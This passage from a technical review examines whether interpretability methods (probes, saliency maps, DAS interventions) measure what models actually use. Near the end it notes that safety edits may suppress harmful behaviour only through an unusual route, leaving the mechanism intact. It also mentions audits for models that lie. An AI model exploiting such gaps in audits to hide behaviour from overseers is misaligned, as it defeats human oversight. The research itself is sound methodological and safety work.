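The probes detected where phrases start and end far better than guessing, but removing this information did not hurt the model. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the model was 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, so the phrase boundaries are clearer evidence that a successful probe can find information the later computation does not use.

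"Later" matters here because BERT may have used the boundaries before the last layer. Predictions did get somewhat worse when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed the boundaries from the middle layers. INLP also removes only what a linear probe can read. After the researchers removed the coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Similar compensation can hide the effect of disabling a component, as noted earlier.

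A second control tested whether the removal had also destroyed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests INLP had removed other information along with them.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that this was a serious problem. They compared INLP with two newer methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, from the average of all other activations to the average of those with that label. LEACE also removes few directions, and its inventors proved that it erases everything a linear probe could use. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy after removing the property, then after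 removing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did in two of the three cases, so the drop in accuracy was not evidence that BERT used the property. INLP had needed to remove up to 779 directions, and BERT's activations have only 768 coordinates, so removing as many random directions left almost nothing. The newer methods passed the random control in all three cases. With them, removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 85 for INLP, so most of the damage in the INLP experiment must have had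 another cause.

The control is also easier for the newer methods, because they remove only 12 to 45 directions, and removing that many at random hardly affects BERT. Like the random errors that researchers compared with SAE errors, random directions may carry little of what the model uses. A stricter control would remove directions that carry as much variance as the erased ones but encode some other property. INLP nevertheless remains popular. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 citations of it since 2024 in papers that mention neither newer method.

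### Attribution maps of random networks

For attribution maps, the random control is a model with randomised weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of trained image classifiers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. If a map explains what a model has learned, it should change when the learned weights are randomised.

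The plain gradient passed this test, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives sharper maps. It failed the test because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using a model.

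In maps from Integrated Gradients and from the product of gradient and input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several groups of layers were randomized, but the signs of the values soon bore no relation to the original ones. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0, so their product with any gradient is also 0, and the map traces the digit even if the gradient is pure noise. Someone who looks only at which pixels stand out would see a sensible explanation.

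In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, although the networks had learned nothing general about digits.

The tests are now a routine check on new methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended them to text and found that, on images, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its image model layer by layer and took the low similarity between maps to suggest that they show what the model sees. This conclusion is too strong, because the low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

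### Objections to the randomisation tests

A map can look the same for a trained network and a random one because of the task rather than the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so good maps of both networks may highlight it. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With Guided Backpropagation as well as the plain gradient, maps of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps of a random network highlighted both pictures.

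Guided Backpropagation therefore depends on the model in some cases, contrary to the broadest reading of the 2018 result. Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps, not measurements over many images. Their result also gives little reason to trust the method on ordinary photographs, where a map that looks the same for a random network still can't help find a fault in a trained one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how researchers compare the maps. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. For two maps A and B, one of its factors is

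(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. In a randomisation test, low similarity counts as success. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. If a map keeps a correlation of 0.3 with its original after randomisation, this factor is about 0.30. If a method ignores the model and draws fresh random noise each time, the covariance is 0 and the factor is about 0.005, so the noise scores better even though it explains nothing.

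Binder and colleagues add that a good map should not change completely, because randomising the later layers leaves part of the model intact. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, it cannot affect the output whatever the later weights are, so a faithful map will still leave it out. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its outputs were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

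Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the model's output fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking from randomisation. This test has a weakness too, because blurred images are unlike those the model was trained on. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but that nobody should use it to rank the methods that pass.

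### Cues that nobody suspected

Auditors often want an attribution map to reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a planted cue. In one case, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the matching class, and as normal if no cue moved more than 10%.

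The maps could reveal a visible cue, such as the tag, when the researchers knew the cue and looked at images that contained it. They worked less well for a blurred background. On images without the cue, which may be all an unsuspecting auditor has, the methods could not reliably distinguish models that relied on the cue from models that did not. Maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the cue in models that did not rely on it.

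The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw attribution maps, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and some saw only the model's predictions. Without a warning about possible cues, no explanation helped them detect the faulty models. Even with a warning, the only explanation that helped was one that measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user has named in advance, and it helped only for visible cues.

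Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that attribution maps may contain evidence that a model relies on a cue, even if people can't see it. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to use the models' explanations to tell the two groups apart. On simple synthetic shapes, the classifier used attribution maps to assign new models to the correct group with 72% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was only 59% to 69% on images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class.

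This classifier is in effect a probe on the maps, so its success does not mean anyone can use the information. It also needed many models already known to rely on the cue, which an auditor looking for an unknown cue would not have.

Cardozo and colleagues ran their own random control, using maps of pure noise. Their classifier scored 51%, as it should. But the similarity measure from the 2022 study gave the noise 0.996 and ideal maps 0.991, so it could not expose a useless method. Binder and colleagues had argued that noise scores close to 0 on SSIM, and the formula allows both results. When two maps have no covariance, the formula's covariance factor is near 0 if their variances are much larger than the constant C and near 1 if they are much smaller.

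Results on text are also mixed. Adebayo and colleagues cite Bastings and colleagues (2021), who planted cues in text and found that the best attribution method varied with the task and the cue. Researchers have also altered attribution maps without changing the model's predictions.

### Random networks as a statistical test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random control into a general test. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the model and calculates

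p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

A small p means random copies rarely do as well. The smallest possible p is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

The paper applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on random networks only in the middle layers. The random networks' activations still depend on the input words, as in the random transformers of Heap and colleagues, and this is often enough to predict such properties.

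A third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. It explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates from the model's word vectors alone, before the first layer. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so towards the end, but much of the apparent map of the world came from the word vectors.

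The experiment left those trained word vectors intact, so it tested what the later layers add, not whether the model had learned any geography. Randomising the whole model would have tested something different, so researchers have to report which parts they randomised. The paper also suggests controls that need less compute for large models, such as shuffling the labels or randomising only a few layers.

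The paper argues that many of the proposed improvements, including restricted probes and random baselines, are already statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one case at a time. This answers the objection that each of these failures calls for a better method rather than statistics. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

### Why passing is not enough

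If a random network gives the same result, the result cannot show what the model learned in training, so any claim about learning must pass this control. Failing it does not refute the weaker claim that the activations contain the information. Random copies of BERT, for example, contain information about sentiment.

Passing a random control rules out only the alternative that the researcher tested. If an attribution method passes the randomisation test, a version that reverses the sign of every number in its maps also passes, because the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation does not change. The reversed map shows evidence for the answer as evidence against it, so at least one of the two versions must be wrong. The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues apply even to maps that depend on the model.

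Developers can also design methods specifically to pass randomization tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified the product of gradient and input so that the outline of the object disappeared when the weights were random. This fixed a real defect, but once developers have chosen a method because it passes a test, passing that test is no longer independent evidence that the method works.

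*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the random control a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all pass. In its example, two components, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces every output. Comparing either circuit with a random network would not reveal that it omits half of the mechanism. The researcher has to intervene to discover this, for example by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The model then outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

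## Causal interventions that give the right answer for the wrong reason

In the earlier sections, researchers usually tried to settle doubts about a probe, a dictionary or an attribution map by changing something inside the model and observing the output. Many treat such interventions as the strongest check an explanation can pass. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that even methods based on correlations, such as SAEs, often rely on interventions as the final test of whether a feature is meaningful.

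When changing an activation changes the output as predicted, researchers infer that the change acted on something the model uses. This inference can be wrong because the altered activation may set off different later computation than a real input would, or because the size of the effect may come from the method that chose what to alter rather than from the model.

### How a patch can open an unused pathway

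DAS often patches a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Patching along a direction v replaces the activation's value along v with the source run's value and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. The patch can change the output only if the two inputs differ along v and the later layers respond to movement along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the inputs can differ along one component of v while the later layers respond to another, unrelated component.

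Their example is a network with three hidden units. It turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x), then adds 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third, so the output is always x. The first unit is disconnected because its outgoing weight is 0. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is 0 on every input. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

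| Direction patched | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the same output as patching the third unit, although it doesn't change that unit. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch splits this difference evenly between the first two units. The second unit then has a value that no input gives it, and its weight of 2 adds the missing 4 to the output. A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that the network stores x in the first two units.

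Language models have many dimensions in which this can happen. Between its attention heads, a model has MLP layers, blocks of neurons that process each token position separately. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs a vector of only 768 numbers, so changes to the neuron activations along at least three quarters of the dimensions don't affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in indirect object identification. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. The researchers trained DAS to find the signal in this MLP, and also in the residual stream, the running vector to which every component adds its output. Each patch was meant to make the model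 favour the wrong name, so they measured how far it reduced the log odds of the correct name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction leaves no preference on average, and a larger reduction means the model favours the wrong name.

| Patched at layer 8 | Reduction in log odds | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
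| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-picking heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

When Makelov and colleagues patched the whole MLP, the model's preference for the correct answer rose slightly, but patching one direction inside the MLP removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output on its own. A held-out test did not expose the problem, even though its prompts used names, places and sentence templates that were absent from training. A random control would have raised suspicion, because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

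The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. Its cosine similarity with the direction that the name-picking heads respond to most was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads known to produce the signal also wrote to this direction.

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the layer's whole activation had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a common way of editing a fact in a model's weights. This may explain why earlier work found that these edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

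### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

One objection is that the test for an illusion can reject a correct answer. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction, which has no effect on the output, and checks whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the full direction moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the remainder moves it only to 1.8. The effect falls by 80%, so the test wrongly labels the direction an illusion.

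This figure depends on whether the remaining part is stretched back to length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching the line that this part spans, which means stretching it. Wu and colleagues write that this would make the loss larger, but it moves the output all the way to 5. The misleading direction also passes this form of the test, because the network has only one output and both directions reduce to the same line. Neither form of the test separates the good direction from the bad one in this network, so Wu and colleagues' broader point holds. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the directions' roles.

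Wu and colleagues also argue that a disconnected part does not make a direction suspicious, because inputs naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, and a true representation will often lie partly along them. They agree that patches like the one in the MLP will be common, but regard them as discoveries about what the network can do.

They found the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right, and they took this as a failure to find anything. The log odds can also halve without any change in behaviour, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the log odds would leave it at about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, so three with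 an effect this size would together switch the answer.

The objection is more serious for factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so DAS could succeed by learning to produce one fixed answer. That would reveal little about how the model recalls facts in general. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, is also an author of that version.

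The two groups agree about where the signal is in GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched about 70% of answers, while patching one in the MLP switched about 4%. The groups disagree about what a successful patch means. It proves that the direction can control the output, whichever pathway the patch activates. But if that pathway is normally dormant, the patch is no evidence that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs.

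### Harmless and harmful departures

The intervention gave the dormant unit in the small network a value that no input produces. Grant and colleagues asked how often interventions create such unnatural activations, and when they matter.

Simple geometry makes it hard for causal interventions to avoid producing unnatural activations. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates eventually leaves the natural region for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that three common interventions moved activations in real models away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with sparse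 autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS).

They call such a departure harmless if it lies in directions that do not affect the later computation. It is what they call pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their constructed networks, a positive score means class A, and one unit contributes

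max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

This unit is 0 on every natural example of either class. One example of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding the difference gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit to 0.5, and the network answers A entirely because of this unit. On the other example of class B, the same intervention makes the network answer A through a unit that real A examples also use, so whether an intervention succeeds for the right reason can depend on the input.

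An unnatural activation can also cause unintended answers in a later context that a test in the first context would miss. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a signal from the surrounding context and a third class, C. With a weak context signal, the patched network answers A, as intended. At a strength of 0.8, it answers C, although no natural example produces that answer at that strength.

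To reduce the risk of activating hidden pathways, Grant and colleagues added a term to the training of DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. But patched activations that are closer to natural ones can still activate hidden pathways, and the researchers had no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones. They also stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A change that has no effect on later layers is harmless to a claim about the output, but may invalidate a claim about a single connection inside the layer.

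### Pathways planted on purpose

In a real model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

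Each planted unit responds to one direction in a later layer, but only above a threshold set slightly higher than the largest value on any test prompt. The unit stays inactive on those prompts, so the model's answers do not change. An intervention can push the activation over the threshold and activate the unit. Liu and Chen could then disable the planted units and see whether the intervention still worked. If it gave the expected answer only with the units enabled, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

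The researchers planted four kinds of pathway and ran about 1.4 million interventions. A silent pathway consists of new units, a hijacked pathway drives one of the model's existing neurons, and a distributed pathway drives 64 of them. An in-range pathway drives 128 neurons but keeps each within the range of values it takes on natural inputs, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen first tried to detect wrong-mechanism successes by measuring how far the patched activation lay from natural ones. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the pronoun task, the two nearest-neighbour measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking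 change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Reversing the measures would not solve the problem, because their scores on the verb task in the Pythia models were close to 0.5.

The same measures looked much better when Liu and Chen included failed interventions. For silent pathways in GPT-2 on the pronoun task, the score was about 0.75 across all interventions but 0.38 across the successful ones. Only the second figure is useful to a researcher who has a successful patch and wants to know whether to trust it.

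Their alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they recorded the range that covers 99.8% of its values in natural runs with the same answer. They then repeated the patched run, forcing every neuron to stay in its range, and computed

HPC = (log odds before clamping − log odds after clamping) / typical log odds on natural inputs

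with negative values set to 0. For example, if the patched model favours its answer with log odds of 4, clamping reduces this to 1, and the typical value is 3, then HPC is 1. Neurons outside their natural range supplied as much of the decision as a whole natural decision normally contains.

The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the four models and two tasks. For the last column, Liu and Chen moved the later activations towards nearby natural ones and then clamped them.

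| Planted pathway | Distance from nearby natural activations | HPC | HPC with the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijacked | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

HPC did well on the first three kinds, but those are the kinds it targets. Clamping a silent unit to its natural range, for example, is almost the same as switching off the planted pathway, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. They treat these results as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the real test. On the in-range pathways, ordinary HPC scored no more than 0.70 in the three larger models. The extra step raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but no method worked reliably for pronouns in Qwen. The exact scores are also somewhat unstable.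 HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76 when they repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware.

DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with any of the first three kinds present, the pathways supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of its successes. On the verb task, this share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. They then prevented DAS from using the model's genuine direction and the 32 directions of greatest variance. On the pronoun task it still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases, mostly through planted pathways. When a shortcut is available, a high success rate after training is therefore weak evidence that DAS has found the genuine direction.

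Penalizing unnatural later activations helped in GPT-2, the only model tested with this penalty. On the pronoun task, it cut the share of successes that relied on the first three kinds of pathway from almost all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS had no access to the genuine direction, the penalty made false successes rarer but did not eliminate them. With hijacked pathways, for example, the success rate on the pronoun task fell from 66% to 17%, but all the remaining successes relied on the planted pathway. Once DAS has been trained to produce natural-looking later activations, they are no longer independent evidence, as with KL divergence for SAEs trained on it.

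Planted pathways show which checks can detect the problem. To estimate how often it occurs, Liu and Chen applied HPC to the unmodified models. With ordinary patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes had an HPC above 1 in any model and task. In Pythia-6.9B, a restricted form of DAS succeeded on about a quarter to a third of prompts, but none of the 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The model's own signal probably extends beyond the directions Liu and Chen had excluded, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

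Qwen was the exception. With restricted DAS at the last token, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task had an HPC above 1. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they cannot confirm the cause without a planted pathway, and later layers may have reacted to the clamping itself.

The low rates are evidence only against pathways that HPC can detect. In the planted models, an HPC above 1 flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds, but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it doesn't cover pathways that run through attention.

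### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

The second problem can arise without any hidden pathway. Suppose the output responds to an activation with gradient w = (2, −1), and switching from one input to another changes the activation by Δ = (2, 3). Patching the whole activation changes the output by

2 × 2 + (−1) × 3 = 1

Patching only the first coordinate changes the output by 4, while patching the complete activation changes it by 1, because the second coordinate offsets 3 of the change. Researchers often take a larger effect as stronger evidence that they have isolated the right part, and by that standard the first coordinate looks four times as good as the complete activation.

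*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, when the output responds approximately linearly, patching one part of an activation has a larger effect than patching the whole activation exactly when the remaining parts together have a negative effect. This is because, if a researcher splits the activation into perpendicular parts and patches each one separately, the changes in the output sum to the change from patching everything at once.

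The choice of coordinates is arbitrary, so a method that searches all directions can do even better than 4. Patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect (w · d)(d · Δ), whose maximum is

½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

In the example this is ½ (1 + √5 × √13), or about 4.53, and the best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. Patching along it moves the activation partly in the direction to which the later layers are most sensitive, which differs from the direction in which the input moved it. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, so training favours going past 1 towards 4.53.

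If w and Δ are perpendicular, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching only along the direction halfway between them changes the output. Like the direction in the MLP, this one combines a part that changes with the input (Δ) and a part that affects the output (w), and neither part does both.

An effect larger than that of patching the whole activation could still be genuine. If the second coordinate represented another property that also changed, patching only the first might isolate the property of interest. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with verb agreement. The original prompt pairs changed the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". On new pairs that changed only the number, the effects of DAS were about as large as before, so the change of noun did not explain them.

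### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the inflation in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the readout, the last token's activation after the final layer. This activation alone determines the next word, so patching all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. They call this the total effect, T.

When DAS was trained with cross-entropy, its effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T between models. Training from the same starting directions with a squared error that is smallest when the effect equals T put the effect a median of 3.0% away from T. A third objective, which compares the model's full next-word probabilities with those of the source run, gave medians of 0.91 T to 1.06 T. Only the objective had changed, so most of the excess must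 have come from cross-entropy.

For tasks with two possible answers, one angle predicts the largest effect that any direction can have. If θ is the angle between w and the average change in the activation, then

largest effect / T = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The median angle was 79.7°, which gives a predicted largest effect of about 3.3. In most models, these predictions were within a few percent of the largest effect a search could find. Testing on new prompts did not reliably remove the excess, because a direction can overshoot on every input. On new templates for indirect object identification with two names, DAS exceeded T in all 13 cases.

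Most published work patches earlier layers, where the whole activation at one position usually carries only part of T. In six small models, patching with DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect in any context tested. Most of those effects were small (median 0.04 T).

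Much of the excess came through attention. A patch can make the last token attend more to the patched position, even when actually changing the input would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their original values, the excess fell by 58%, while the effect of patching the whole activation fell by only 10%. Liu and Chen's clamping test would not cover a pathway like this, so their low rates don't conflict with these results.

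The table shows some results for one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The patches come from runs on reviews of the opposite sentiment.

| Where they patched | Whole activation | DAS | DAS with attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 T | 0.31 T | 0.30 T |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 T | 0.86 T | 0.09 T |
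| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 T | 0.01 T |
| Readout | 1 T | 2.98 T | 2.98 T |

"Cherished" at layer 10 appears nearly three times as important as "sweet" at layer 2 when measured by DAS alone, but patching the whole activation reverses their ranking.

The choice of target matters in these layers too. A squared error aimed at T still gave inflated effects, since most locations do not carry all of T, but one aimed at the effect of the whole activation at the same location came close to that effect. So the objective controls the size of the effect, but it doesn't identify the right direction, since many directions can have the same effect.

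### Published results and a reporting check

CausalGym is a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts by how strongly their patches change the output on 29 tasks. At every model size, DAS scored a median of two to three times higher than the baseline, whole-activation patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped two sets of token positions, which affected 19 of the tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat the baseline in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code and retrained DAS, it still beat the baseline on all 19 tasks at the five model sizes they re-ran.

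DAS was also the only method trained to produce a larger effect, so the ranking may reflect that training objective rather than better localisation. CausalGym's own selectivity scores, which use control tasks like those used for probes, support this reading. On the median task, DAS was no more selective than the baseline at seven of nine model sizes.

Not every published conclusion changes. CausalGym used DAS to trace how a model handles words such as "ever", which need "no" or something similar earlier in the sentence. Whole-activation patching showed the same path. In another study, a sentiment direction scored 109.8% on a scale where the whole activation scores exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, the score was 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the excess over 100% may have been chance.

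They propose that anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction should also take three steps:

- Measure the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the setting in which it contributes most.
- Report the ratio of the two effects, and attribute any clear excess to the training objective rather than counting it as stronger evidence about that place.
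- If the learned direction has an effect but the whole activation does not, do not conclude that the model uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. All this requires no training and at most five runs of the model per pair of inputs.

The check compares only the sizes of effects, so it can miss a wrong mechanism whose effect happens to be the right size. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, the misleading direction and the whole activation both change the output from 1 to 5, so the ratio of their effects is exactly 1. The check would have exposed the direction in GPT-2's MLP, where the figures were 46.7% for the direction and −8% for the whole activation. The check can also understate what a model does, because it leaves out any effect that the model produces only through three or more parts of a sentence together.

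### Claims that survive both problems

A patch that reliably changes the answer on new inputs still shows that the direction can control that answer, whatever the pathway or the size of the effect. This is enough for steering a model, but Grant and colleagues' example with class C shows why the tests have to cover the contexts in which the model will run.

To show that a place in the model carries some information to the output, patching the whole activation gives better evidence than patching along a learned direction. The model computed the copied activation itself, and nobody fitted anything to make the patch succeed. But the rest of the model is still processing the other input, so the mixture may be unnatural. In Pythia-410m, patching two words of a film review in one of the later layers changed the output by about 120% of T, more than replacing the whole text did. A result near zero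 can also hide two mechanisms that cancel out, and it applies only to the inputs tested.

The claim that a particular direction is the one the model uses needs the most support. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream comes closest to having enough, because the researchers knew which attention heads write to it and which read from it, and removing the part that the reading heads ignore made little difference. But patching this direction had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), so the size of its effect should not count as evidence for the claim. Existing tests also could not rule out a pathway that keeps every neuron within its normal range.

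Tanyel and Ayvaz point out an untested consequence for safety. If developers train an edit to remove a harmful behaviour and the behaviour stops, the edit may have suppressed it through a route the model does not normally use, leaving the original mechanism in place.

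## Circuits, probes and dictionaries tested on held-out behaviour

An edit that works through a mechanism the model does not normally use may stop working when the inputs change. Held-out tests can catch this failure because they use new inputs.

The value of such a test depends on how different the new inputs are. Many tests use new examples of the same task. For example, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods, includes a private test set for indirect object identification with names and objects that do not occur in the public data. A test set like this can reveal that a method has memorised particular words. Testing on new names exposed the non-linear alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues, but testing on new names, places and sentence templates did not expose the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's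 MLP.

A stricter test uses new kinds of input, such as more complex sequences, another language or a different reason to lie. This test matters more to an auditor because people will use the model on inputs its developers never tried.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

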